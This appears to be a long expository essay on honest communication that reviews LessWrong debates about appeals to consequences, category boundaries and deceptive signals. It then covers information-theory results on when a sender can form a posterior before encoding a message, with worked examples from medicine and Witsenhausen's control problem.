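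Other participants described cases where the separation fails. Someone may need to be overconfident in a plan to complete it without giving in to temptation. Someone deciding whether to cooperate may pause, and a partner who notices may draw conclusions from the pause, so merely considering betrayal can change the outcome. A working programmer added that the separation never completely works in software either.

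### When speaking has bad effects

Jessica Taylor wrote a dialogue in 2019 about whether the harm a statement might do is a fair objection to it. In it, Carter investigates a charity that saves puppies from drowning. The charity spent $1.2 million last year and reports saving 2,170 puppies, or $553 each. After talking to former employees, Carter calculates that it saved only 138, at about $8,700 each. Quinn replies that it is bad to say this whether or not it's true, because donors will give less and more puppies will drown.

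In logic, an appeal to consequences is the mistake of inferring that a claim is false because its truth would be unwelcome. Quinn doesn't make that mistake, because Quinn argues only that Carter should keep quiet. But Quinn's reason for protecting donations is that the charity does good work, and Carter's figures cast doubt on that. If Quinn's objection ends the discussion, they will never learn whether the charity does good work, and so whether the objection was a good one.

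Taylor doesn't require people to say every true thing they know. Carter accepts that individuals may privately weigh the consequences before speaking, and that a group may adopt general rules, such as one protecting privacy, because of their effects. Carter objects to raising the harm a statement might do in the middle of a dispute over facts.

Jeff Kaufman (2019), in *Appeals to Consequences*, thought the puppies were a misleading example because Carter's statement does more good than harm. It encourages donors to care about results and might redirect money to better charities. Kaufman offered a harder case, in which Carter has run a small study of a new infant vaccine and found more autism in the group that received it. The finding may be real, in which case doctors should abandon the vaccine, or further research may show that something went wrong with the study. But newspapers might announce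 that scientists have finally admitted that vaccines cause autism. Parents would then refuse other vaccines, and people would die of measles.

Kaufman advises telling other researchers, the regulator and anyone who might fund a larger study, but not the mainstream media. More generally, Kaufman recommends talking freely with friends and colleagues, who share enough context to interpret a remark, and taking more care on some topics as the audience widens.

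Another commenter accused Taylor of mixing up private beliefs and public statements. The distinction is clear enough for one person, since Quinn can believe that the charity saved 138 puppies and tell nobody. It is much less clear for a group, because most of its members know only what others have told them. Someone replied that when people discourage a claim, the group goes on believing the opposite.

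A calculation supports this reply. Suppose half of 100 charities are effective, and independent checkers examine all of them. The checkers find a serious problem at 80% of the ineffective charities and mistakenly find one at 10% of the effective ones. If they always report problems, 45 effective charities and 10 ineffective ones will escape criticism, so an uncriticized charity has an 82% chance of being effective. If the checkers keep quiet to protect donations, nobody criticizes any charity and the chance is 50%. Donors who know about the silence lose useful evidence, while those who don't will still put the chance at 82%.

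For someone who already knows a fact, the harm of stating it may matter only to what they say, but a rule against stating it changes what everyone else can know. A group can still sometimes trust a belief it protects from criticism, depending on how it learned it before restricting discussion. One commenter argued that if people suppress the evidence against a belief, the belief is unreliable and so can't justify the suppression. Another replied that this argument can't be right about suppressing Holocaust denial. Investigators established the facts when no such restriction was in force, and some people know them from experience.

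Kaufman's vaccine researcher does less damage to group knowledge than Quinn would, because the people best able to check the finding hear about it first. But private discussion can't fully replace public discussion. A commenter observed that when friends work out what they think together, they mostly draw on arguments and evidence that strangers have published. If those strangers have all left out whatever might be misused, the friends will be reasoning from a biased sample.

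### Moving the boundary of a word

Even a speaker who hides nothing has to use words that each cover many different things. In 2021 Zack Davis argued on LessWrong that people shouldn't adopt "unnatural categories", whose boundaries someone has drawn for reasons other than prediction. Davis reasoned that a category is a compressed model of the world, since someone who hears "dolphin" can predict fins, a tail and much else about an animal they haven't seen. Changing the category's boundary therefore changes the predictions.

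Davis illustrates the compression with a factory that sorts objects. Most are either blue and egg-shaped, and contain the metal vanadium, or red and cubic, and don't. A machine scores each object's blueness and "eggness" on eight-point scales. A full table of probabilities for every combination of blueness, eggness and vanadium has 128 entries. But if the machine sorts objects into blue eggs, red cubes and a small "other" category, and treats the features as independent within each, it needs only 57 numbers. With more features, the saving would be much larger. An unlimited agent could keep the whole table and wouldn't need the categories.

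A smaller version shows what happens when someone moves a boundary. It has eight equally common objects, each scored for blueness and then eggness. The blue eggs score (5, 6), (7, 6), (6, 5) and (6, 7), and the red cubes score (0, 1), (2, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 2). A listener hears an object's label and guesses both scores. Her squared error is the sum of the squares of her two mistakes, so her best guess is the average of the objects that share the label.

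| What the listener hears | Her best guess | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No label | (3.5, 3.5) | 13.5 |
| "Blue egg" or "red cube", with the usual meanings | (6, 6) or (1, 1) | 1.0 |
| The same labels, but the cube at (2, 1) counts as a "blue egg" | (5.2, 5) or (0.67, 1) | 4.9 |

The new labels are still much better than silence, but the average error is almost five times what it was. The listener in the last row knows exactly where the new boundary lies. If nobody had told her, she would have kept guessing (6, 6) and (1, 1), and her average error would have been 6.0. In Davis's full example, the error similarly falls from 13.63 to 1.38 with the natural categories, but only to 4.12 with irregular ones.

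To explain why someone might choose the worse labels, Davis imagines that the programmer of the sorting machine has a stake in the firm that supplies the objects, and that the factory pays the firm $2 for each object labelled a blue egg and $1 for each labelled a red cube. In the small version, relabelling one cube as a blue egg raises the payment from $12 to $13, and the factory wears out its drills looking for vanadium in the cube.

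Davis accepts that categories can depend on goals. As with the doctor's one-bit reports of severity, the most useful bit depends on what the listener wants to know. If she wants to estimate a random number from 1 to 8, hearing whether it is above 4 reduces her expected squared error from 5.25 to 1.25, while hearing whether it is odd reduces it only to 5. Similarly, a chemist who had never met a human being would see no reason to group cyanide with hemlock. People group them as poisons because they want to stay alive, and human biology determines which substances belong in the group.

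This resembles the view that goals determine the question and evidence determines the answer. Here, goals determine which features to predict and how much each kind of error matters, and the data then determine the best boundary. This is a good argument against moving a boundary to please a supplier. It gives less support to separate vocabularies, because speakers who care about different features can each have excellent categories and still find it hard to translate between them. Davis also concedes that squared error is a somewhat arbitrary measure. For example, 2 is more like 12,342 than like 3 if only oddness and evenness matter.

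Davis accepts that other aims might sometimes outweigh predictive accuracy. For example, advocates for animals might want "meat" to include plant-based substitutes that don't taste much like it, because the wider meaning could change what people eat and prevent a great deal of suffering. Davis grants that this might be the right thing to do, even though people could then predict less about a food from hearing it called "meat".

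### Fireplaces and gold bars

Dai replied with a case in which people stretch a word for convenience and deceive nobody. In the example, someone invents a "neural fireplace", which makes everyone in a house hallucinate a fire. Most people like it about as much as an electric or fuel-burning fireplace, so they ask their architects for "a fireplace" and expect to get whichever kind is cheapest. The word now covers devices that work in completely different ways, but using it keeps the instruction short and leaves the architect free to save money.

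In rate-distortion terms, specifying one of three equally common devices takes about 1.58 bits. If the client doesn't care which she gets, those bits don't reduce her expected loss. They would be worth sending if she lived in the country and needed heat when a storm cut the power.

Davis answered that the three devices do form a natural group for someone who cares only about the experience of a fire. Davis said people who want to call the new device a fireplace should argue that the experience is what matters, not that the head of Neural Fireplaces, Inc. is a friend who would be sad if it weren't called one.

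Dai saw no difference in principle, because "things our friend would like us to treat as interchangeable" is a feature too, and people who are fond of their friend may care about it. The respectable argument also has a drawback, since people can no longer infer from the word "fireplace" that a device gives off heat. Davis replied that the friend presumably wants to make a product people like, and a new definition won't improve the product. Dai answered that this depends on the friend, who might be happy for people to buy out of sympathy, and that the buyers might be happy to do so.

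Dai has the better of this exchange as far as deception is concerned. If everyone knows what the word covers and why, nobody has been fooled. Davis's point about prediction survives, because anyone who does need heat must now use more words. The example also shows that the best category for thinking and the best one for giving instructions can differ. An architect has to distinguish the three devices to install them, even if "fireplace" is all the client should say. (Davis has also written, in "Schelling Categories", about boundaries people choose because others can settle on the same ones.)

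Davis also claimed that adopting a less accurate category is functionally the same as lying some fixed proportion of the time. For example, a dealer might deliver 40 gold bars and 40 silver ones with a receipt for 60 gold and 20 silver. He may be lying, in a place where a third of the bars that sellers call gold are silver. Or he may openly use "gold" for both gold bars and silver bars with odd serial numbers. In both cases the buyer reads the same receipt, gets the same metal and expects one in three "gold" bars to be silver.

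Ben Pace objected that the two cases often differ. If someone announces that "book" will now also cover vegan chocolate bars, you have a decent idea of what you might receive, but if it will also cover a few random things, you might receive something that could kill you.

The gold bar example supports Pace once the buyer has a little more information. Suppose the receipt identifies each bar by serial number, and half the bars of each metal have even numbers. Under the announced definition, all 20 even-numbered "gold" bars are gold, and only the 40 odd-numbered ones are in doubt. If the dealer lies at random, the serial numbers don't help, and every "gold" bar has a one-in-three chance of being silver. So Davis's equivalence holds for a buyer who sees only the totals. But a buyer has to remember the announced definition to benefit from it, and one with limited memory who deals with many sellers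 may forget it.

### Lies that everyone expects

A commenter asked Davis how a new definition could be deceptive if the speaker was open about it. Davis replied that the same reasoning would excuse a liar whose listeners already knew how often he lied. Davis uses fireflies to work through this problem in *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* (2020). A male exploring a patch of forest has a one-in-three chance of finding a mate and a one-in-six chance of meeting a predator. Otherwise, he will find nothing. Mates flash to attract him. Then a predator evolves the same flash. At first he takes every flash for a mate, so when a predator flashes, the probability he assigns to a predator being there falls from one in six to zero. The signal misleads him and benefits the predator.

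After many generations, his descendants adapt. When they see a flash, they now assign a probability of two thirds to a mate and one third to a predator. If the flash comes from a predator, they have therefore correctly raised their probability of a predator. Davis was testing a definition on which a deceptive signal makes the receiver less accurate and benefits the sender. The predator's flash no longer counts as deceptive under that definition.

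Davis thinks something is still wrong with the flash. Brian Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett suggest that signals get their meaning from the cases in which sender and receiver both want to communicate. On that account, the flash means "mate" because mates gave it that use, and the predator exploits that meaning.

Davis's commenters found simpler problems. In one, you are looking for something that is equally likely to be north, south, east or west of you. Two thirds of witnesses tell the truth, and the rest send you in the opposite direction. If it is north and a hostile witness says "south", your probability for north rises from 25% to 33%, so you have become more accurate about the true answer. But your probability for south rises to 67%, and you walk the wrong way. Another commenter imagined a population in which 49% of people are good and honest, 49% are evil but admit it, and 2% are evil and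 lie about it. If a stranger says he is good, the chance that he is rises from 49% to 96%, even after you allow for the liars, so an evil liar gains your trust.

Manolo Martínez (2019), in *Deception as cooperation*, argues that such definitions have the opposite fault because they can count a fair arrangement as deceptive. His example is a game from Skyrms's work on signalling. One of three equally likely states holds. The sender sees which it is and sends a signal, and the receiver chooses an act. Each entry below gives the sender's payoff, then the receiver's.

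| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| State 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| State 3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

The sender wants to hide the difference between states 1 and 2, because a receiver who can't tell them apart will choose act 3, which guarantees a payoff of 8, over guessing between the other two acts, which averages 5. If the sender always hides the difference, the average payoffs are 10 for the sender and 8.67 for the receiver. If the sender always reveals it, they are 4.67 and 10.

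A fair-minded designer might aim for the midpoint, with average payoffs of 7.33 and 9.33. Martínez gives a code that achieves it, using a different signal to prompt each act. In state 1, the sender prompts act 3 with 70% probability and act 1 otherwise. In state 2, it prompts act 3 with 30% probability and act 2 otherwise. In state 3, it always prompts act 2.

Suppose state 2 holds and the sender prompts act 3. The receiver knows the code, so she lowers her probability for state 2 from 33% to 30% and raises her probability for state 1 to 70%. The sender gets 10, but would have got only 2 if the receiver had been fully informed, because she would have chosen act 2. Skyrms counts a signal as deceptive if it moves the receiver's probability for some state in the wrong direction and the sender does better than if the receiver had known the truth. This signal meets both conditions, although it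 belongs to a code that treats both sides equally.

This signal is a good counterexample to the idea that deceptive signals, so defined, must be exploitative. Don Fallis and Peter Lewis have proposed a stricter test, under which a signal is deceptive if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. Martínez shows that this signal counts as deceptive on that test too, because it raises the receiver's Brier penalty, summed over the three states, from 0.67 to 0.98. But that result depends on the uneven split between 70% and 30%. If the sender prompts act 3 half the time in both state 1 and state 2, the average payoffs are the same, but the signal raises the receiver's probability for the true state from 33% to 50% and her penalty falls to 0.5. So the stricter test doesn't rule out a fair compromise in this game.

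The code is cooperative only in a limited sense, because the two sides' interests partly conflict. Martínez notes that the fair compromises aren't equilibria, so at least one side could gain by departing from them. For example, the sender would do better by always prompting act 3 in states 1 and 2, as long as the receiver kept following the code. The two sides would need some way to hold each other to the agreement.

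Davis (2021), in *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"*, says a signal can be deceptive even when it belongs to a shared code. Davis wants to distinguish descriptions made to reflect the facts relevant to a decision from those made to control someone else's decision. An example of the second kind is a health agency that advises the public against masks during a pandemic so that doctors won't run out. A commenter replied that the agency would lose credibility and so have less influence over what people did next time.

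A speaker isn't deceptive just because she has too little time. If sender and receiver have the same payoffs, no signal can meet Skyrms's second condition, because a receiver who knew the truth would choose whatever was best for both of them. A doctor with one minute may use "stable" for two different conditions, and her colleague may become more confident in the wrong one. But she wants the same outcome for the patient as he does, and gains nothing from his mistake.

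## Theorems: when forming a belief first and encoding it second loses nothing

When a sender and a receiver want the same outcome, the sender sometimes provably loses nothing by working out what is true before choosing what to say. The proofs come from engineers who study *remote source coding*, a problem Roland Dobrushin and Boris Tsybakov introduced in 1962. In this problem, a sender wants to inform a receiver about a quantity X, but she sees only noisy evidence Y about it and can send only a limited number of bits. For example, a doctor sees a patient's test results but not the infection itself, and a satellite photographs the ground through haze.

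In the estimate-then-encode procedure, the sender estimates X from Y and then compresses her estimate. She could instead compress Y directly and leave the estimating to the receiver, or use a rule that turns evidence into messages without estimating anything. It isn't obvious that estimating first is best, because an estimate leaves out most of the evidence, and the receiver might be able to use some of it.

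### Squared error

Suppose the loss is the square of the receiver's mistake. Let V be the sender's best estimate, which is the average value of X given what she has seen, or E[X|Y]. The receiver's guess, X̂, depends on the message. His mistake is the sum of the sender's own mistake and his mistake about her estimate:

$$X - \hat X = (X - V) + (V - \hat X)$$

Squaring this gives two squares and a cross term, 2(X − V)(V − X̂). Once Y is fixed, so is V − X̂, while X − V averages zero because V is the average of X. The cross term therefore averages zero too, which leaves

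$$E(X-\hat X)^2 = E(X-V)^2 + E(V-\hat X)^2$$

The first term is the sender's own error, which no message can change. The second is the error in describing V. So the sender should compute V and then describe it as well as her bits allow, as if the receiver wanted to know V itself. *Transmission of noisy information to a noisy receiver with minimum distortion* (Wolf and Ziv, 1970) works out the best sender and receiver for this loss, and *Shannon Bounds for Quadratic Rate-Distortion Problems* (Gastpar and Sula, 2024) gives a short derivation.

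The result holds even for a single message. Suppose the sender and receiver have agreed on a list of messages, each of which leads the receiver to a particular guess. The sender's best message is always the one whose guess is closest to V, so if two sets of evidence give the same V, the same message is best for both.

For example, suppose X is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and Y is X plus independent noise with the same distribution. On average, half of any reading Y comes from X and half from the noise, so V = Y/2. Y has variance 2, so V has variance 2/4 = 1/2. The sender's own error is the rest of X's variance, which is also 1/2.

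With one bit, the sender can say whether V is positive or negative. The receiver then guesses the average of V on that side of zero, about 0.56 or −0.56, which adds 1/2 − 1/π, or about 0.18, to the error. A sender who encodes a long series of readings together can do better. By the rate–distortion function for normal distributions, each bit per reading can cut the added error to a quarter, so with one bit per reading she can bring it as close as she likes to 0.125.

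| Bits per reading | Added error, one reading at a time | Added error, theoretical limit | Total error at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.059 | 0.031 | 0.531 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.008 | 0.508 |

If the sender could see X itself, the first bit could cut the total error from 1 to 0.25, rather than to 0.625. Kipnis, Rini and Goldsmith (2015), in *Indirect Rate-Distortion Function of a Binary i.i.d Source*, found that, for yes-or-no quantities too, an extra bit helps less when the observations are noisier.

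*Compress-and-Estimate Source Coding for a Vector Gaussian Source* (Song, Rini and colleagues, 2017) studies the reverse order, in which the sender compresses her raw readings as faithfully as she can and the receiver does the estimating. Engineers may prefer this because it can be hard to build an estimator into the sender. In the example above, this order does as well as estimating first at the theoretical limit, because V is just half of Y. It can do worse when there are several readings. Suppose the sender has a second instrument that produces only noise, with variance 1, and she can send two bits for each pair of readings. If she estimates first, she ignores the second instrument and adds 0.031 to the error. If she tries to reproduce both readings, she uses 0.75 of her two bits on noise and adds 0.088. With half a bit or less per pair, she would use it all on the useful reading, and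 both orders would give the same error.

Engineers also use "separation" for Shannon's theorem that a sender can design compression and error correction independently. That theorem deals with noise between the sender and the receiver, whereas in remote source coding the noise is between the world and the sender. Gündüz, Wigger and colleagues (2024) stress in *Joint Source-Channel Coding* that Shannon's separation is optimal only in the limit of very long messages. The squared-error result does not require long messages.

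### Other kinds of loss

Hans Witsenhausen extended the argument to other losses in 1980. Let *d*(*x*, *x̂*) be the loss when the truth is *x* and the receiver guesses *x̂*. The sender doesn't know *x*, but she can replace this loss by its expected value given her evidence:

$$\hat d(y,\hat x) = E[d(X,\hat x)\mid Y=y] = \sum_x P(x\mid y)\,d(x,\hat x)$$

Every code has the same average loss under the new measure as under the old one, so the sender now has an ordinary problem of compressing evidence she can see. She needs only her posterior, P(*x*|*y*), because the evidence enters the formula only through it.

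Armstrong (2026), in *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck*, calculated how many bits a sender wastes by describing more than her posterior. Suppose the doctor runs the earlier test for infection twice. One positive and one negative result, in either order, leave the probability of infection at its initial 20%. Mixed results occur in 18% of patients, and the two orders are equally common, so a message that also gave the order would use an extra 0.18 bits per patient on average. Armstrong proved that ignoring distinctions that don't change the posterior saves exactly those bits and keeps all the information about the infection. If the loss is the logarithmic score, a sender who keeps only her posterior does as well as one who keeps all her data, however few bits they can send.

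When the loss isn't squared error, the sender usually has to keep more of the posterior than its average. Suppose that on the earlier severity scale, one patient is equally likely to be at level 2 or 3, and another is equally likely to be at 1 or 4. Both average 2.5, so she can send the same message about either patient to a colleague whose loss is squared error. A colleague deciding about intensive care, which is right only at level 4, needs different messages, because the first patient has no chance of needing it and the second has a 50% chance. Kipnis and colleagues note that for other losses, the total error doesn't generally split into the sender's error and the error in describing her estimate.

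Sending only a best guess can also lose something. Furutanpey and Bunte (2026) point out in *On Task Scope and Information Retention in Source Coding* that posteriors of 0.6 and 0.9 on a yes-or-no question both make "yes" the best guess, but a mistake about the second is more serious. Suppose two patients have these probabilities of infection, and a doctor has time to tell her colleague about only one. He will treat that patient as infected and the other as uninfected. If she mentions the 90% patient, he will make 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 mistakes on average. If she mentions the 60% patient, he will make 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3. A doctor who had recorded only "infected" for both would have to pick at random, and her colleague would make 1.0 mistakes on average.

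Furutanpey and Bunte also rebuilt pictures of two blue birds, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak, from the internal features of an image-recognition network. A chestnut patch on the wing helps distinguish the two species, but it faded in images rebuilt from later layers. Programs trained to tell the birds apart were right 93.3% of the time using a late layer's features directly, and 82.5% of the time using the rebuilt images. The network's original classifications hadn't changed, so a description can be good enough for one task and still lose what another task needs.

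Witsenhausen's substitution is exact for average loss. If the sender instead wants to keep the chance of an unacceptably large error low, the substitution gives the same performance only in the limit of very long series of readings, according to *On the Second-Order Achievabilities of Indirect Quadratic Lossy Source Coding* (2024). In shorter series, the random variation around the average also matters. The posterior is still enough, because the sender can use it to calculate the chance of a large error.

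### Messages over time

A doctor on a ward sends many messages, and her patients' conditions change between them. Yüksel's *On Optimal Causal Coding of Partially Observed Markov Sources* (2010) analyses this kind of problem. At each step, the sender takes a noisy reading of a changing quantity and immediately sends one of a fixed number of messages, and the receiver immediately acts. The quantity's next value depends only on its current value and chance. The sender and receiver both want to minimise total loss over all steps, and the sender knows which messages have arrived.

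Yüksel's Theorem 2.4 shows that the sender loses nothing if she forgets her readings and bases each message on only her current posterior and a record of what she has already sent. The proof works backwards from the last step, where the expected loss from each possible message depends only on her posterior and on what the receiver has already heard. At earlier steps she must also consider how a message will affect later ones, but her current posterior already contains all the information about the future that her old readings provide.

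Suppose the doctor puts the probability of infection at 69%, and each hour an infected patient has a 10% chance of recovering and an uninfected patient has a 10% chance of becoming infected. An hour later the probability is about 65%, and another positive test raises it to 94%. These figures are the same whichever earlier readings led to the 69%.

The record of past messages is useful because the sender can build on what the receiver knows. Suppose a severity score from 1 to 8 moves up or down by one every hour. Sending the score takes three bits, but if the receiver knows the last score, sending "up" or "down" takes only one.

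That record gets longer with every message. Theorem 2.5 shows that an optimal sender can replace it with the receiver's resulting belief about her posterior, as long as she also keeps track of the time. In symbols, her posterior and his belief about it are

$$\pi_t = P(x_t \mid y_0,\ldots,y_t), \qquad \Xi_t = P(\pi_t \mid q_0,\ldots,q_{t-1})$$

where *y* stands for the readings and *q* for the messages. Histories that leave the receiver with the same belief no longer need separate records. If the colleague knows that the score is 5, the doctor doesn't have to remember whether he heard that it had gone up from 4 or down from 6.

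Yüksel calls these results unsurprising because the posterior is itself a quantity that changes over time, and the sender sees it perfectly. Witsenhausen, and later Jean Walrand and Pravin Varaiya, had already proved similar theorems for senders who see the source perfectly. Yüksel adds that a version of Theorem 2.4 still holds when the receiver has limited memory, but the proof of Theorem 2.5 doesn't carry over in general.

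The theorems are easiest to apply when the quantity changes linearly, all the noise is normal and the loss is squared error. The posterior is then a normal curve whose width at each step doesn't depend on the readings, so the sender only has to describe its mean. A *Kalman filter* computes this mean by correcting the previous estimate with each new reading. Yüksel proved that a sender loses nothing by running the filter first and then encoding its output in a way that takes account of what the receiver already knows.

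To extend the earlier normal example, suppose that after the first reading X drifts every hour by a random normal step with variance 1/2, and the sender then takes another reading with the same noise as before. The drift raises her error from 1/2 to 1, and the reading brings it back to 1/2. Her new estimate is halfway between her old estimate and the new reading.

Now suppose she can send one bit an hour. Her estimate moves every hour by a step with variance 1/2, which adds 1/2 to the receiver's error about it. One bit can cut a normally distributed error to a quarter at best, so in the long run the receiver's error about her estimate can't stay below 1/6, because (1/6 + 1/2)/4 = 1/6. The filter's own error adds another 1/2, so the total is at least 2/3. Even unlimited bits couldn't remove the filter's error, as *Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds for Bit-Constrained Stochastic Optimization*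 (2026) notes for problems of this kind.

### Conditions for separate stages

These theorems apply to a single sender. When two senders see different evidence about a changing quantity, their individual posteriors may not be enough for optimal encoding, as Yüksel showed with a counterexample.

The sender must also be able to compute and remember an exact posterior. The theorems limit how many bits she can send, but not how much she can compute or remember. A posterior over every combination of 20 yes-or-no findings contains more than a million probabilities, far more than a doctor can hold in mind. Computers have difficulty too, because the receiver's belief can take a continuous range of values. *Optimal Source Coding of Markov Chains for Real-Time Remote Estimation* (2025) describes earlier work that rounded this belief to find a nearly optimal code, and *Reinforcement Learning for Near-Optimal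 Design of Zero-Delay Codes for Markov Sources* (2023) uses a learning algorithm to look for such codes. As Armstrong points out, the exact guarantees no longer apply once a sender relies on an approximate summary.

A third condition is that the encoder can use any rule for turning estimates into messages. Some hardware can only divide a reading's scale into unbroken intervals. *Design of Threshold-Constrained Indirect Quantizers* (Doubchak, Philosof and colleagues, 2024) explains why the two-step design can then fail.

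Finally, the sender's best plan is to describe her estimate as accurately as possible only if she and the receiver share a goal. Their goals differ in *Semantic Rate Distortion and Posterior Design* (2026), where the receiver tries to estimate X but the sender wants that estimate to be close to her own noisy observation. A sender in such a conflict may prefer a less informative message. She can still choose it from her posterior alone, because her expected loss depends on the evidence only through that posterior. But if others react to what she knows, as the buyer does in Wei Dai's house sale, she may be better off not knowing it.

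### Where goals come in

If these conditions hold, the sender can form her beliefs before she knows who will be listening. The doctor doesn't have to adjust her 69% to suit her colleague, but the message she should send depends on his decision. Suppose her posterior is equally likely to be 20%, 69% or 95%, and she can send one bit. If her colleague has the ordinary antibiotic, which is worth giving when the probability is above one third, she should tell him whether it is. If he has only the risky one, she should tell him whether the probability is above 75%. Sending the wrong bit adds about 0.7 units of harm per patient with the ordinary drug and 0.8 with the risky one.

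Engineers apply this principle in task-oriented communication. Gündüz and colleagues describe the aim as sending only the information that the receiver's task requires, so the designer must know the task. *The Performance of Compression-Based Denoisers* (2025) contrasts remote source coding, which assumes a known loss, with compression that has no specified loss.

Goals also determine what X is. The theorems cover the doctor's handover only if X includes everything about the patient that matters to her colleague's decisions, such as the penicillin allergy, and not just the cause of the fever.

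A doctor with limited memory does the encoding when she decides what to remember. If she has all the evidence at once, the theorems still imply that she loses nothing by diagnosing first and then choosing what to store, provided she already knows what her colleague will need. But if the evidence arrives throughout her shift, she would have to carry an exact posterior from hour to hour, and a memory that holds only four findings may be too small for that.

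## Counterexamples: when the two steps must be designed together

A single sender who shares her listener's goal can discard her raw evidence once she has computed her posterior. Yüksel proves, with an example that uses only three coin flips, that this is no longer safe with two senders.

Call the flips z₁, z₂ and z₃, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Alice and Bob want to help Charlie guess z₃, and all three share a loss equal to the square of Charlie's error. Some of what they see is a comparison of two flips, written z₁ ⊕ z₂ ("exclusive or") for the first two, which is 0 if the flips match and 1 if they differ.

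| | Alice sees | Alice may send | Bob sees | Bob may send |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | z₁ | one bit | z₁ ⊕ z₂ | nothing |
| Step 2 | z₂ ⊕ z₃ | one bit | nothing new | one bit |

They can get z₃ right every time if Alice reports each observation as she makes it and Bob reports his at step 2. Suppose the flips are 1, 0 and 1. Alice sends 1 and Bob reports that the first two flips differ, so Charlie knows that z₂ is 0. Alice also reports that z₂ and z₃ differ, so z₃ must be 1.

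Now suppose Bob stores only his belief about the present state, which by step 2 consists of z₂ and z₃. He saw whether z₁ and z₂ match, but because he doesn't know z₁, he still gives each of the four combinations of z₂ and z₃ a probability of 1/4. He would have stored the same belief if he had seen the opposite result, so his memory contains no information about what he saw, and he has nothing useful to send. Charlie learns z₁ and whether z₂ and z₃ match, which leaves z₃ equally likely to be 0 or 1. The best guess is 1/2 and the loss is 1/4, the same as if nobody had sent anything.

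Bob's belief is as accurate as his evidence allows, but his observation matters only in combination with things other people know. Similarly, a nurse might notice that a patient took a white tablet without knowing which of two drugs is white. She still gives each drug a 50% probability, so she writes "drug unknown". The pharmacist knows which drug is white and could have identified it if the nurse had reported the colour.

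Bob could avoid the loss by storing probabilities for every combination of the three flips. A match would leave only the four combinations in which z₁ equals z₂, and a mismatch would leave the other four, so he could recover his observation from his belief. He could also update on Alice's first message before discarding anything. Hearing z₁ would tell him z₂, which he could then send. Yüksel's result concerns a sender who may remember the earlier messages but whose belief doesn't take them into account. The example therefore shows that a sender can lose by storing only what bears on his own estimate of the present, not that beliefs are the wrong thing to store.

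But wider beliefs take more memory. A belief about three flips needs eight probabilities, whereas Bob's observation is a single bit, so he would do better to write down what he saw. Yüksel notes that separation can hold again if the senders share their beliefs to form a joint one, but sharing also uses messages.

The loss also depends on z₂ carrying over from step 1 to step 2. Yüksel proves that if the quantity is drawn afresh at every step, several senders lose nothing by using only their current readings. Patients' conditions carry over from hour to hour, so doctors are in the harder case.

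### Rounding one number at a time

Yüksel's senders can use any rule to turn what they remember into a message, but many devices can't. A typical analogue-to-digital converter takes a continuous voltage and rounds each reading separately to one of a fixed number of levels, always by the same rule. Engineers call this scalar quantization, while vector quantization encodes several numbers together. For normally distributed numbers and many bits, scalar quantization leaves about 2.7 times the squared error of the best vector method, even if the numbers are independent.

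With vector quantizers and squared error, a sender should compute the best estimate and then compress it. Shlezinger, Eldar and Rodrigues (2018) found in *Hardware-Limited Task-Based Quantization* that this is generally not best with scalar converters. They studied devices that form weighted sums of their readings, pass each sum through an identical converter with evenly spaced levels, and combine the results digitally. In the case they solved exactly, the best estimates are weighted sums of the readings, so the device could convert them directly.

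When none of the estimates is redundant, direct conversion is optimal only if they are uncorrelated and have equal variances. (In the paper's notation, the covariance matrix of the *k* estimates must be **I**/*k*.) Suppose two uncorrelated estimates have variances 4 and 1, and each converter has four bits, or 16 levels. The converters are identical, so both need a range wide enough for the more variable estimate, and the less variable one is rounded more coarsely than necessary. By Shlezinger and colleagues' formulas, with a range of three standard deviations, direct conversion adds 0.18 to the squared error, while the best design adds 0.10. The best design amplifies the less variable estimate relative to the other, then mixes the two so that both converters receive signals of equal variance.

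They also simulated a radio receiver that estimates the strengths of a signal's echoes from 120 noisy readings. Over 10,000 runs, direct conversion did slightly worse than the best design when there were two unknown strengths, and considerably worse when there were eight and few bits. At five bits per unknown, rounding hardly mattered.

This is a milder failure than Bob's. The best design feeds its converters weighted sums of the estimates, so a device that kept only its estimates could still produce those sums. The loss comes from sending the estimates as computed, not from estimating first. A handover form that scores every symptom on the same five-point scale has a similar fault, because a symptom that varies little will nearly always get the same score.

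In Shlezinger and colleagues' second application, a designer has to know how much the device can send before deciding how much evidence to merge. The device has 60 readings of four numbers each and must estimate how variable the underlying signal is along four known directions. No small set of weighted sums gives the best estimate, so the researchers had the device add up its readings in groups before converting the sums to bits. Larger groups mean fewer sums, which leaves more bits for each but loses more of the evidence. With a budget of 160 to 480 bits, 20 groups worked best, and above that 30 did. Converting all 60 readings separately was usually worse than ignoring the data and guessing the average.

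### Actions that also signal

The best-known example of this kind comes from Witsenhausen, who published it in 1968. A number x₀ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. A first controller sees it exactly and can move it to x₁, at a cost of *k*² times the square of the distance. A second controller sees x₁ through noise with variance 1, subtracts a guess u₂, and pays the square of what is left. They share the total cost:

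$$J = E\big[k^2(x_1-x_0)^2 + (x_1-u_2)^2\big]$$

The problem is hard only because the first controller sees x₀ and the second doesn't. If both saw it, the first could leave the number alone, the second could subtract it exactly, and the cost would be zero.

In standard control problems with squared costs and normal noise, the best rules are linear, which here means that the first controller multiplies x₀ by a constant. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous, 2025) gives Witsenhausen's equation for the best constant. In the usual test case, where *k* is 0.2 and σ is 5, the equation has two equally good solutions. The first controller can keep about 96% of x₀ or about 4%, and the cost is 0.96 either way.

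Witsenhausen's nonlinear rule moves every positive number to 5 and every negative number to −5. These moves add substantially to the total cost, but they let the second controller identify the value almost perfectly, because the two values are ten units apart and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The total cost is 0.40, and using more than two target values lowers it further.

| First controller's rule | Cost of moving | Cost of the second controller's error | Total |
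|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the number alone | 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Keep 96% of it | 0.002 | 0.958 | 0.96 |
| Move it to 5 or −5 | 0.40 | under 0.001 | 0.40 |
| Move it to 4 or −4 | 0.363 | 0.002 | 0.365 |
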